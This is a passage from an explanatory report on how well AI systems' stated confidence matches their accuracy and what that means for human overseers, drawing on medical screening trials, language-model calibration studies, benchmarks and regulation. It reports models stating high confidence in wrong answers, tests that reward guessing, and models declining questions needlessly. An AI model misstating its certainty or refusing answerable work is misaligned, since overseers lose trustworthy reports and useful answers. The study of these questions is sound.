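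CoDoC's benefit depended on how good the AI was compared with the doctors. Dvijotham and colleagues tested it with five commercial AIs that screened chest X-rays for tuberculosis in Dhaka, Bangladesh. Adding deferral to three of them let the system correctly clear 1.7 to 5.0 percentage points more of the people without tuberculosis. The two strongest AIs gained nothing. Training CoDoC on the test answers brought them almost no improvement, so a better deferral rule based on their confidence scores would hardly have helped.

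All these results come from simulations that use opinions doctors had already given in their normal work. If doctors saw only the cases where the AI's confidence was low, they would see more disease and fewer easy images, and might judge the images differently.

#### The MASAI trial

MASAI, a Swedish trial of mammography screening, tested a related idea on patients as they came in. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each examination, or to screening with AI support. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

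*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) explains that the developers set the scale so that about a tenth of examinations would receive each score. The score therefore ranks examinations but does not estimate a woman's chance of having cancer. This is the fixed-share approach to deferral, which needs little calibration and keeps the workload predictable.

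*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. Interval cancers are cancers that doctors diagnose after a negative screening result, before the next round or within two years. The table combines these results with earlier results on workload and detection. The interval cancer counts come from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

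| Result | AI support | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for more tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers detected at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

With AI support, radiologists made 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers per woman screened. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial therefore shows that AI support wasn't much worse by this measure, but not that it prevents interval cancers.

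Screening with AI found 76 more cancers but led to only 11 fewer interval cancers, so many of the extra cancers probably would not have been diagnosed within the two years without AI. Some would have been found at the next screening, and a few might never have caused harm. Hernström and colleagues found no increase in the least aggressive kind of in situ cancer, which is some evidence that the extra detections were useful.

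Random assignment makes this much stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison, but the trial tested several changes together. Radiologists could also see the AI's scores and, for higher-risk examinations, its marks on suspicious areas. They had instructions to recall women in the top 1% of risk unless the finding was an obvious false positive. The trial can't show how many of the extra cancers they found because of these aids rather than the rule for assigning readers.

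Updating the AI can also change what the rule does. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one on past examinations. The older version gave its top score to 87.1% of the cancers detected at screening, and the newer one to 93.5%. Both versions gave their top score to about 45% of interval cancers.

Other screening programmes are giving the AI more responsibility. In *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, Allegretto reports on a study in which radiologists didn't read the two thirds of examinations that the AI rated low risk. Detection rose by 15%, but recalls rose by nearly as much. Healthcare in Europe (2025) describes a Dutch study that used the AI's uncertainty to decide which mammograms needed a radiologist. One of its researchers said "We're not there yet" about sending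 women home based on the AI's assessment alone. In November 2026, England began a trial that will involve nearly 700,000 women, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

### When underconfidence is costly

Underconfidence does harm when few people are available to check a model's output. Radiologists in MASAI's AI group made about 1.15 readings per examination. If the AI had used a fixed confidence threshold and never been confident enough to leave an examination to one reader, radiologists would have made at least two, which would have eliminated the reduction in readings.

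MRI scans can be scarce too. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) reports on a trial that used AI to identify women at high risk of breast cancer despite a clear mammogram. The rate of "early detection failure" was more than five times lower among those who had an extra MRI scan. If an AI put too many women in the high-risk group, scans would go to women unlikely to benefit, and others might have to wait.

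Delay adds to the harm when a condition gets worse quickly. At Emory, half of the true sepsis alarms came less than 1.4 hours before doctors first ordered relevant tests or antibiotics on their own. If each check takes 10 minutes and nine false alarms are ahead of a true one, staff reach the patient after an hour and a half, so in at least half of the cases the alarm gives them no head start. A lower threshold can trigger some alarms earlier, but that helps only if staff can keep up with them.

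People can also start to ignore frequent warnings, as the gauge experiment and the habit of overriding drug alerts suggest. In the example with a 1% event rate, the lowest threshold flags 95 of the 100 ill patients but produces almost 3,700 alarms. If tired staff act on only 40% of them, they reach 38 ill patients. A higher threshold flags 50 ill patients with 275 alarms. If staff act on 90% of those, they reach 45. Staff therefore reach fewer ill patients with the more cautious setting, even though it flags almost twice as many.

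A low threshold still makes sense, despite many false alarms, when a check is quick, a miss is very harmful and staff keep responding. Calibrated risks let a hospital estimate in advance how many checks a threshold will require and how many cases those checks will find. With uncalibrated scores like Epic's, each hospital has to work this out from its own records.

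## Measurements of current language models

An overseer has to choose between accuracy and calibration only if the more accurate models are worse calibrated. Larger and more accurate language models usually state more reliable confidence levels too, but there are enough exceptions that an overseer can't assume this.

### Whether stronger models are worse calibrated

ffrench-Constant and colleagues gave 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google the same 200 multiple-choice questions three times. Each question had four options, and the models stated the probability that their answer was right. Someone who guesses at random and honestly says 25% gets a Brier score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse than that, although they were right between 55% and 69% of the time.

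Each company's larger model generally scored better than its smaller model of the same generation. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 had a Brier score of 0.103 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6 had 0.145 (lower is better). Some of that advantage is accuracy, because the Brier score reflects accuracy as well as calibration.

For the same reason, the study's best-known claim, that the most accurate model is not the best calibrated, is weaker than it sounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate and the study ranks Opus 4.6 as the best calibrated, but both have a Brier score of 0.103. Opus is ahead only before rounding, and the difference is smaller than each model's variation between runs. A fairer comparison is between each model's score and A(1 − A), the score it would have got by stating its overall accuracy, A, as its confidence on every question.

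| Model | Accuracy | Brier score | Score with constant confidence | Gain from varying it | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 | 0.040 | 0.086 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 | 0.062 | 0.067 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.182 | 0.079 | 0.069 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.190 | 0.041 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 70.5% | 0.133 | 0.208 | 0.075 | 0.083 |
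| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 | −0.120 | 0.344 |

By this measure, Opus 4.6's stated confidence was about twice as useful as Gemini 3.1 Pro's. Opus also did better on a smoothed version of ECE, scoring 0.059 to Gemini's 0.115 (lower is better). So the claim is probably true of these two models, though their tied Brier scores don't show it.

In the table, GPT-5 Nano is a weaker but better-calibrated alternative to Claude Opus 4.5. It was 4 points less accurate, but its confidence was better calibrated and more informative. However, it failed to give a usable answer to nearly a fifth of the questions, and these were scored as guesses with 25% confidence, which may make its results look better than they should. Flash-Lite has neither advantage. Its overseer would do better to ignore its stated confidence and assume that every answer has a 55% chance of being right.

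In a test of longer tasks, smaller models succeeded less often and overestimated their success more. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) asked models to predict, before starting a command-line task, whether they would complete it. The large open model GLM-5.2 succeeded 73% of the time and overestimated its success by 13 percentage points. Two models with about 9 billion parameters, Tmax-9B and Qwen3.5-9B, succeeded 55% and 42% of the time and overestimated by 22 and 38 points. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both gave themselves an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none of its 32.

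### Whether the confidence supports good decisions

Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, propose a score for confidence based on what happens to people who act on it. A user with threshold t gains 1 by accepting a right answer, loses t/(1 − t) by accepting a wrong one, and gets 0 by ignoring the answer. The Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS) averages the results over users with thresholds spread evenly between 0 and 1. If a model states confidence s, everyone with a threshold below s accepts the answer, which therefore contributes:

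Right answer: s

Wrong answer: s + ln(1 − s)

A wrong answer stated with 50% confidence loses 0.19 points, one at 90% loses 1.40, and one at 99% loses 3.62. Understating confidence in a right answer forfeits at most the 1 point it could have earned, but the penalty for overstating confidence in a wrong one has no limit. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) warns that one near-certain error can dominate a model's score. The largest penalties reflect users for whom a mistake is a disaster, so the score suits an overseer in that position better than one who can tolerate some errors.

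Ignoring a model scores 0, so a negative BAS means that these users, taken together, would be better off without its answers. Wu and colleagues tested 12 models, most of them now old. All 12 scored above zero on medical exam questions and below zero on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions.

Larger and more accurate models tended to score better, but there were some clear exceptions on SimpleQA. Grok-3 was the most accurate model, with 32.9% right, and scored −0.90. OpenAI's open model GPT-oss-120b got only 12.0% right but scored −0.66, because it was less often certain when it was wrong. Llama 3.3 got 19.4% right and scored −2.97. An overseer who trusted the models' stated confidence would have done better with GPT-oss than with Grok-3 or Llama 3.3, but better still without any of them, since all three scores were negative.

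Recalibration raised the scores of the five models Wu and colleagues tried it on to between 0.00 and 0.03. Almost all of this large improvement came from lowering the models' confidence to match their overall accuracy. A model that is right 19.4% of the time and gives 19.4% as its confidence on every question would score 0.020. The recalibrated Llama scored only slightly higher, at 0.024, because its confidence barely distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. Asking Llama for three candidate answers with a probability for each raised its score from −2.97 to −0.25 without using any labelled answers, so some of its original overconfidence came from how the researchers had asked the questions.

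### Too sure on hard questions, not sure enough on easy ones

Overall averages hide both overconfidence and underconfidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2025 and earlier on six sets of questions. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. But most were underconfident on science trivia and school reading comprehension, which were easy for them, and overconfident on logic puzzles from the law school admission test.

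Those sets differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, which varies only the difficulty. Each prompt gives the model a person's sex and an age they have already reached. The model predicts their age at death and gives the probability that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the true probability for any prediction. The models' probabilities averaged 34.2% for a margin of 1 year, where the true figure was 9.6%, and 80.5% for a margin of 20 years, where the true figure was 92.0%.

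People make the same two errors. Confidence changes less with difficulty than accuracy does, so it is too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. An overseer with an 85% confidence threshold would redo a typical answer with the 20-year margin, although it has a 92% chance of being right.

*Beyond Confidence* (2026) found the same shift toward overestimation in all 12 models when they rated their own ability. A GPT model's estimates matched its accuracy almost exactly on a standard set of questions but were 43 percentage points too high on a hard set. A Claude model's estimates went from 8 points too low to 17 points too high.

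LifeEval also found that models with similar accuracy can differ widely in calibration. Guesses by models that reason at length before answering had a 54.2% chance of being right on average, compared with 52.8% for the other models and 56.8% for the best possible guesses. The average ECE was 0.037 for the reasoning models and 0.150 for the others. Claude Haiku 3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro both had a true chance of about 53 to 54%, but Claude Haiku 3 stated 79.8% confidence on average, while Gemini 2.5 Pro stated 53.4%. An overseer could therefore choose Gemini 2.5 Pro for its calibration without losing accuracy.

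### Predicting success on 100 open conjectures

A model can discriminate between problems it will and won't solve even when its stated probabilities are far from accurate. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved conjectures from geometric analysis, each of which it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The model stated its chance for each one, then worked on them all for about three weeks. The researchers excluded 13 problems, such as those already solved or without a clear true-or-false answer. On the remaining 87, the model gave itself an average chance of 61.7% and settled nine, or 10.3%.

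| Chance the model gave itself | Problems | Solved | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| 60–69% | 19 | 1 | 5% |
| 70–79% | 17 | 3 | 18% |
| 80–89% | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| 90% | 1 | 0 | 0% |

The model's Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by rating every problem at 50%. But its AUROC was 0.714, so a problem it solved usually had a higher rating than one it didn't. Its success rate was 3.3 times as high on the problems it rated at 75% or higher (4 of 17) as on the rest (5 of 70).

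A mathematician with time for 17 problems can use these ratings to decide where to start. Attempting the 17 highest-rated problems would have produced four solutions, while a random 17 would have produced fewer than two on average. But the mathematician can't use the ratings to predict how many solutions to expect, since the stated chances add up to about 54. They also can't set a threshold such as "attempt anything above 80%" and expect most attempts to succeed. They could treat a rating of 80 to 89% as a 38% chance, but that figure comes from eight problems and has a standard error of 17 percentage points.

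Even the ranking is uncertain with only nine successes. If the ratings carried no information, the 17 top-rated problems would still include at least four of the nine about 7% of the time. Some of the solutions also share a method, so the nine successes are not independent.

The model probably looked more overconfident because it chose the problems itself. Choosing problems with a high estimated chance of success favours those where the estimate is too high, so the model might have been less overconfident about a list that someone else drew up. The study also can't show whether the model recognises problems it has little chance of solving, because the model left those off the list.

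Overconfidence wastes time in this work but does little other harm. The researchers had every solution checked in Lean, a program that verifies proofs, so a confident but wrong proof could not be accepted. Most overseers have no such check on the answers they accept.

### Confidence that doesn't point to the errors

Two models with similar accuracy can give an overseer very different amounts of useful information. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026), models answered 41 finance and insurance questions, three times each, by searching a folder of invented documents. When the folder also contained irrelevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 78.9% of the time and Claude Fable 5 77.9%. The table divides their answers by stated confidence.

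| | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers stated below 90% | 5 | 37 |
| Errors among them | 4 | 14 |
| Answers stated at 90% or higher | 118 | 81 |
| Errors among them | 22 | 9 |

GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence in its high-confidence answers averaged about 98%, but only about 81% of them were right. (When the folder held only the relevant documents, it stated at least 90% confidence in every answer and was right 83% of the time.) An overseer who checked every answer with a stated confidence below 90% would find 4 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 26 errors. For Fable, the same rule would mean checking 37 answers and would find 14 of its 23 errors, about twice as many as checking 37 answers at random.

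Several things make this comparison less certain. Fable gave over half of its answers after it had run out of search budget and had to answer, compared with a fifth for GPT. Fable may have stated lower confidence partly for that reason. The table also leaves out four more of Fable's wrong answers because they had no usable confidence figure. The grading program marked some right answers wrong because of how they were written, so GPT's real overconfidence is probably smaller than 17 points.

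On some tasks, a model's confidence is misleading. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) showed six models three short handwritten exam answers about happiness and asked them to match the writers to three labels: a 17-year-old man, a 28-year-old woman and a 45-year-old man. Random matching would be right a third of the time.

| Model | Right | Average stated confidence |
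|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% |

An overseer using these averages and an 80% threshold would accept DeepSeek V4's answers and reject Fable 5's. Confidence was no better a guide to a single model's answers. In five of the six models, it was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or higher when the answer was wrong.

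Lee chose the texts to defy expectations. The youngest writer was the most formal, and the weaker models took formality as a sign of age. Three texts chosen this way can show that confidence is sometimes misleading, but not how often. Calibration also depends on the task, since GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was almost exactly right on these texts but about 17 points too high on the finance questions.

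Results can be much better on familiar topics. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, asked DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 about 100 trivia questions. The confidence the models stated with their answers had AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94, and ECEs below 0.05. Each model made fewer than ten errors, so these figures are rough.

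In the same experiment, a change of wording was enough to produce underconfidence. When Meyer and colleagues showed DeepSeek Flash its own answers and asked how likely they were to be true, its estimates averaged 77.6%, although 90.9% of the answers were right. When they reworded that question without changing its meaning, the estimates for between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed an 80% threshold. An overseer who used that threshold to accept or reject answers would decide differently on those answers because of the wording alone.

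### Scoring models that may decline to answer

Models can also decline questions they are unsure of, and the best-known test of this is AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which has 6,000 difficult factual questions in fields such as law, health and software. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one −1, and a partly right answer or a refusal 0. The index is the average multiplied by 100:

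Index = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

Leaving aside partly right answers, an answer with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average. That is positive only when p is above 50%, so a model gets the best expected score by answering whenever it is more likely right than wrong. The models' instructions don't include this threshold, only that a model should answer only if it is confident and that declining is better than being wrong. A model that answered only when it was at least 90% confident would be following these instructions, but it would score lower on average than one that used the 50% threshold.

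Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get right:

Hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined)

A model can achieve a low rate by declining the questions it would get wrong, or by declining nearly all questions. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate on the list, 1%, but it was a tiny model and far from the top of the index. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0% and an index score of 0, and that score would have ranked it fourth of the 36 models in the original test.

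#### The price of declining too often

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 70 right and 30 wrong. Its index is 40 and its hallucination rate is 100%. A more cautious version declines 40 of the questions, of which it would have got 24 right and 16 wrong. It now has 46 right answers and 14 wrong ones. Its hallucination rate falls to 26%, but its index also falls, to 32, because the overseer loses more right answers than wrong ones.

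Whether those refusals were needless depends on the overseer. If a wrong answer subtracts 4, the cautious version scores −10 and the original −50. If the overseer has to spend ten minutes researching each declined question, the cautious version also adds almost seven hours of work. Neither the index nor the hallucination rate includes that time.

#### The latest results

At the start of November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with an index of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 was the most accurate model, with 68% right, and its index implies that it got about 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's hallucination rate of 11%, together with its index, implies that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong.

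Gemini 4 Carbon is a current example of a less accurate model that scores better because it declines to answer more of the questions it would get wrong. If the overseer accepts every answer and gains nothing from a refusal, Gemini 4 Carbon is more useful whenever a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right one does good. With a loss of 4 points per wrong answer, it would earn about 40 points per 100 questions, while Fable 5.1 would lose 20. The test can't show whether Fable 5.1 would have given its 22 wrong answers low confidence scores if asked. If so, an overseer could set those answers aside and still benefit from the additional questions it gets right.

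Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. But it was not among the top three on the index, so it must have got fewer than half the questions right. It suits an overseer who must avoid errors and has another way to answer the questions it doesn't answer.

A model can sometimes make fewer errors without giving up much accuracy. In March 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Gemini 3 Pro with 56% of questions right and an index of 16, and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 55% right and an index of 33. The older model therefore got about 40% wrong and the newer one 22%. Overall progress has been quick, even though the test is now harder because Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy. In the original version a year earlier, the best index was 4.8 and only three models scored above zero.

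### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai and colleagues, blames the tests that developers use to judge their models. Most of these tests give no credit for declining to answer and no penalty for a mistake. Suppose two models both know the answers to 80 of 100 four-option questions. One declines the other 20 and scores 80, while the other guesses and scores 85 on average. A developer who keeps the higher-scoring model keeps the one that guesses, and repeating that choice throughout training produces a model that rarely admits doubt. If each wrong answer lost a point, the guesser would score 70 on average, and the developer would keep the model that declines.

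The argument explains why models answer when they should decline, but not fully why they state high confidence when they do answer. A model could guess and honestly report 25% confidence. But models never have to state their confidence on ordinary tests, so the tests don't reward them for stating it honestly. Michael and colleagues suggest another cause, that training on human ratings may reward a confident tone because people like it. The two explanations are compatible, and both place the problem in the later stages of training.

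*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that models trained to follow instructions are more overconfident than their base models. The trained models still have an internal signal of confidence, but the confidence they state doesn't reflect it well. Adjusting the models' activations so that stated confidence matched the signal cut expected calibration error from 0.36 to 0.11 in one case and from 0.35 to 0.03 in another. This suggests that later training mostly makes stated confidence less accurate and leaves much of the underlying information intact, but it doesn't show how much of the harm comes from tests that reward guessing.

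### How far confidence training carries over

If developers could permanently train a strong model to give reliable confidence estimates, overseers would have little reason to accept a weaker one. Such training works well on questions like the ones it used. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models to predict, before answering a multiple-choice question, whether they would get it right. Before training, the correlation between the models' stated confidence and their accuracy was 0.04. After training, their predictions had a correlation of 0.73 with their accuracy on topics left out of the training.

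After the models were trained on arithmetic, their predictions followed accuracy almost perfectly on similar problems. On science and medical questions, which were further from the training problems, the predictions instead followed consistency, which is how strongly a model favours one option over the others.

Consistency is often a good proxy for correctness, because a capable model that always gives the same answer is usually right, but it fails on questions where the model always gives the same wrong answer. Qwen3.5-9B, trained on some medical topics and tested on others, predicted success on many questions that it almost never got right. Such high-confidence errors do the most harm to an overseer who checks only answers below a confidence threshold. Sampling the model again doesn't reveal them either. In the trivia experiment, four of DeepSeek Flash's nine errors came back unchanged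 in all three extra samples.

Yax and colleagues suggest that a model may be unable to detect such errors itself, because it holds a false belief as firmly as a true one. They tested only small models that answered without reasoning first. A model that works through a problem or looks something up has more chances to notice a mistake.

Other recent attempts to carry confidence training from one subject to another have had mixed results. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports no stable benefit when a method trained on one kind of problem, such as mathematics, was applied to another, such as factual recall. *Shared Experience, Separate Learning* (2026) reports that confidence training on mathematics helped with factual questions. Its method uses a separate model, trained to judge the main model's answers on examples from several stages of the main model's training.

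Variety in the training data may matter more than the method. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) found that confidence estimates for AI agents carried over best between similar tasks. But an estimator trained on seven different datasets had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.118 on a test left out of its training data, while the better of two estimators trained directly on that test had an ECE of 0.142. An ECE of 0.118 is still large for an overseer with a 95% confidence threshold.

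For now, an overseer who moves a model to a new kind of work needs to measure its calibration again. *Zuse* (2026), which describes a family of models for European languages, reports that the average calibration error for separate sources of questions was more than twice the error for all of them pooled, because pooling let overconfidence on some sources cancel underconfidence on others. The errors varied with the task and hardly at all with the language. An overseer who switches such a model from German to Danish for the same task can probably keep the old threshold, but switching it from grammar questions to contracts requires a new set of checked answers.

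## What laws and deployment policies ask for

Overseers would need to measure less if developers had to publish how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Neither the EU's AI Act nor US guidance on medical software makes this a general requirement, but both require related things, such as declared accuracy, outputs that people can interpret, or reasons that a professional can check.

### The EU AI Act

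Most of the duties in the AI Act, adopted in 2024, concern "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The Act calls the developer of a system the "provider" and the organisation using it the "deployer". Three of the Act's articles affect what an overseer learns about a system.

Article 13 requires that deployers be able to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must state the expected accuracy, the circumstances that could change it and, when appropriate, how the system performs for particular groups of people. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively, which includes letting them interpret its output correctly, override it and stay aware of automation bias. Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy", which the provider must declare in the instructions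 along with the metrics used.

None of the three articles mentions calibration. Articles 13 and 14 arguably imply it, because an overseer who sees "95%" on answers that are right 73% of the time can't interpret that output correctly. But a provider could also solve the problem by explaining in the instructions what "95%" means, or by removing the confidence figure, which would leave the overseer with less information.

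Declaring only a model's accuracy could mislead a buyer choosing between models W and S from the worked example. The buyer would see 80% for W and 85% for S and choose S, but an overseer who takes stated confidence at face value gets more value from W when the penalty for a mistake is 4. If the provider also declared how often S is right when it states 95% confidence, the overseer would know to solve those cases themselves and would do better with S. For this overseer, publishing accuracy at each confidence level helps as much as requiring S to be calibrated.

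Article 14's approach to automation bias looks weak given the evidence. Parasuraman and Manzey's review found that neither training nor instructions prevent it, and most people in the second city experiment recognised that their AI was overconfident but did not make better decisions. The article also names only over-reliance, although rejecting right answers can do harm too. Article 14 has a more concrete safeguard for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. In most uses, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, however confident the system is.

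These duties don't apply yet. The European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) records a June 2026 vote to postpone them until the necessary standards and support measures are in place. The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Stand-alone high-risk systems now have until 2 December 2027, and AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028. The other main changes described in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) are new prohibitions, broader permission to process personal data to detect bias, and a larger enforcement role for the EU's AI Office. None of these requires providers to calibrate their models. Forthcoming technical standards could include calibration among the metrics that providers report.

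### Medical software in the United States

Since 2016, US law has exempted some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device. The software must meet four criteria, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance on them in January 2026. The fourth is that professionals can "independently review the basis" for a recommendation and don't have to rely primarily on it (quoted in Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance*, 2026).

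The criterion concerns reasons rather than confidence. It assumes that a doctor will think through each recommendation, so a confidence figure would only help the doctor decide how closely to look. The experiments by Cohen and colleagues give this approach mixed support. Written explanations helped people far more than probabilities did on law school questions, but on visual puzzles an explanation made people more confident without making them more accurate. Under the exemption, the FDA also does not review the accuracy or calibration of software that meets all four criteria.

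Law firms describe the 2026 revision's treatment of automation bias differently. JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* reports that the FDA removed a discussion of automation bias and urgent decisions from its account of what counts as supporting a professional. AGG's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* reports that the guidance still warns of automation bias and treats software for time-critical decisions as a device. A sepsis alarm is an example of such software. The two accounts are compatible if the FDA now considers these issues under the fourth criterion, which requires that a professional be able to review the basis for a recommendation, since a doctor with seconds to act can't do that.

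For software that does count as a device, the FDA sometimes assesses the person and the software together. Its guidance on programs that mark suspicious areas on medical images recommends studies in which the same clinicians read images with and without the program. In 2021, the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten principles for machine learning in medical devices. One is to focus on the performance of the human and AI as a team, "rather than just the performance of the model in isolation". Calibration isn't among the ten. The FDA's draft guidance of January 2025 on AI-enabled devices adds advice on labelling and monitoring performance after release.

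### Voluntary frameworks and technical standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework recommends documenting the limits of a system's knowledge and how people will oversee its output. It also recommends that measures of accuracy account for how people and AI work together. It calls for "measures of uncertainty" in performance tests, but these describe how precise a test result is. A developer can follow that advice by reporting 85% accuracy, give or take 2 points, without reporting how confident the system was in each answer.

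NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI addresses the overseer's problem more directly. It defines "confabulation" as confidently stated false content, and it lists both over-reliance and aversion to algorithms as risks. An earlier NIST report, *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), includes the principle that a system should operate only when it is sufficiently confident in its output. In effect, the system defers when its confidence falls below a threshold, which works only if its confidence is reliable near that threshold.

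Some fields have explicit standards for calibration. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 guideline for researchers who publish clinical prediction models, includes calibration and discrimination among the measures to report. EU banking law makes a form of calibration compulsory. Banks that use their own models to set their capital must estimate the default rate for borrowers in each rating grade, regularly compare it with the actual rate, and investigate when the two are too far apart.

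The banking rule works because banks usually find out within a year or so whether a borrower has defaulted, and large banks have many borrowers in each grade. The estimates also go straight into a formula for how much capital a bank needs, so an error directly affects that amount. An overseer of a language model may never find out whether an unchecked answer was right. A similar rule for language models would therefore have to require someone to check a sample of the accepted answers.

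### What AI developers publish

OpenAI reported calibration directly in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4. On a set of exam questions, the model's expected calibration error rose from 0.007 before the later stages of training to 0.074 after them. More recent reports mostly give rates of factual errors and refusals. OpenAI's September 2026 launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna*, has a section on factuality but none on calibration. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 divides answers to factual questions into right, wrong and declined.

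Reporting refusals separately is useful. In September 2025 OpenAI published these results for two small models on SimpleQA, the set of difficult factual questions:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

GPT-5-thinking-mini was slightly less accurate than o4-mini, with 2 fewer right answers per 100 questions, but it also gave 49 fewer wrong ones. For an overseer who accepts every answer, o4-mini is more useful only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about 1/25 of the benefit from a right one. GPT-5-thinking-mini was right on only 46% of the questions it answered, and the table doesn't show which of those answers to trust, so an overseer would also need to know how its confidence varied among them.

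#### Instructions to the models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the version of 29 October 2026, honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version similar to the old in philosophy and practice.

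A version that OpenAI (2025) published a year earlier had a detailed section on uncertainty. Its rule of thumb was that a model should mention its doubts whenever they would or should affect what the user does, and take more care when mistakes are more harmful. This fits the theory of the overseer's decision, in which confidence matters only if it changes whether the overseer accepts an answer or checks it. But a model usually doesn't know the user's threshold for accepting an answer without checking it.

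The section also ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. Needless doubt therefore counts as a fault. In one example, a model correctly recalls a well-known string of characters but adds "If I remember correctly", which OpenAI marks as a minor issue.

However, the ranking alone doesn't determine when a model should hedge. Suppose a confident right answer is worth 10, a hedged right answer 8, no answer 0, a hedged wrong answer −8 and a confident wrong answer −10. If p is the chance of being right, a confident answer is worth 20p − 10 on average and a hedged one 16p − 8. Answering confidently is best when p is above 50%, and not answering is best below that, so the model should never hedge. If a confident wrong answer is worth −26 instead, the ranking is the same, but the model should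 hedge when p is between 50% and 90%. Two models could therefore follow the same ranking while one answers confidently above 50% and the other only above 90%.

Under the October 2025 version, models were also to express doubt in ordinary language by default, such as "I think" or "I'm not sure", and to avoid percentages unless a user or developer asked for them. That suits conversation, but an overseer with an 80% threshold can't apply it to "I think" without knowing how often such answers are right. Inability to give numbers doesn't explain the default, because *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words* (2022) had already shown that GPT-3 could learn to state well-calibrated confidence, as a percentage or in words such as "high confidence". The model also stayed moderately calibrated on questions of a different kind from those it was trained on.

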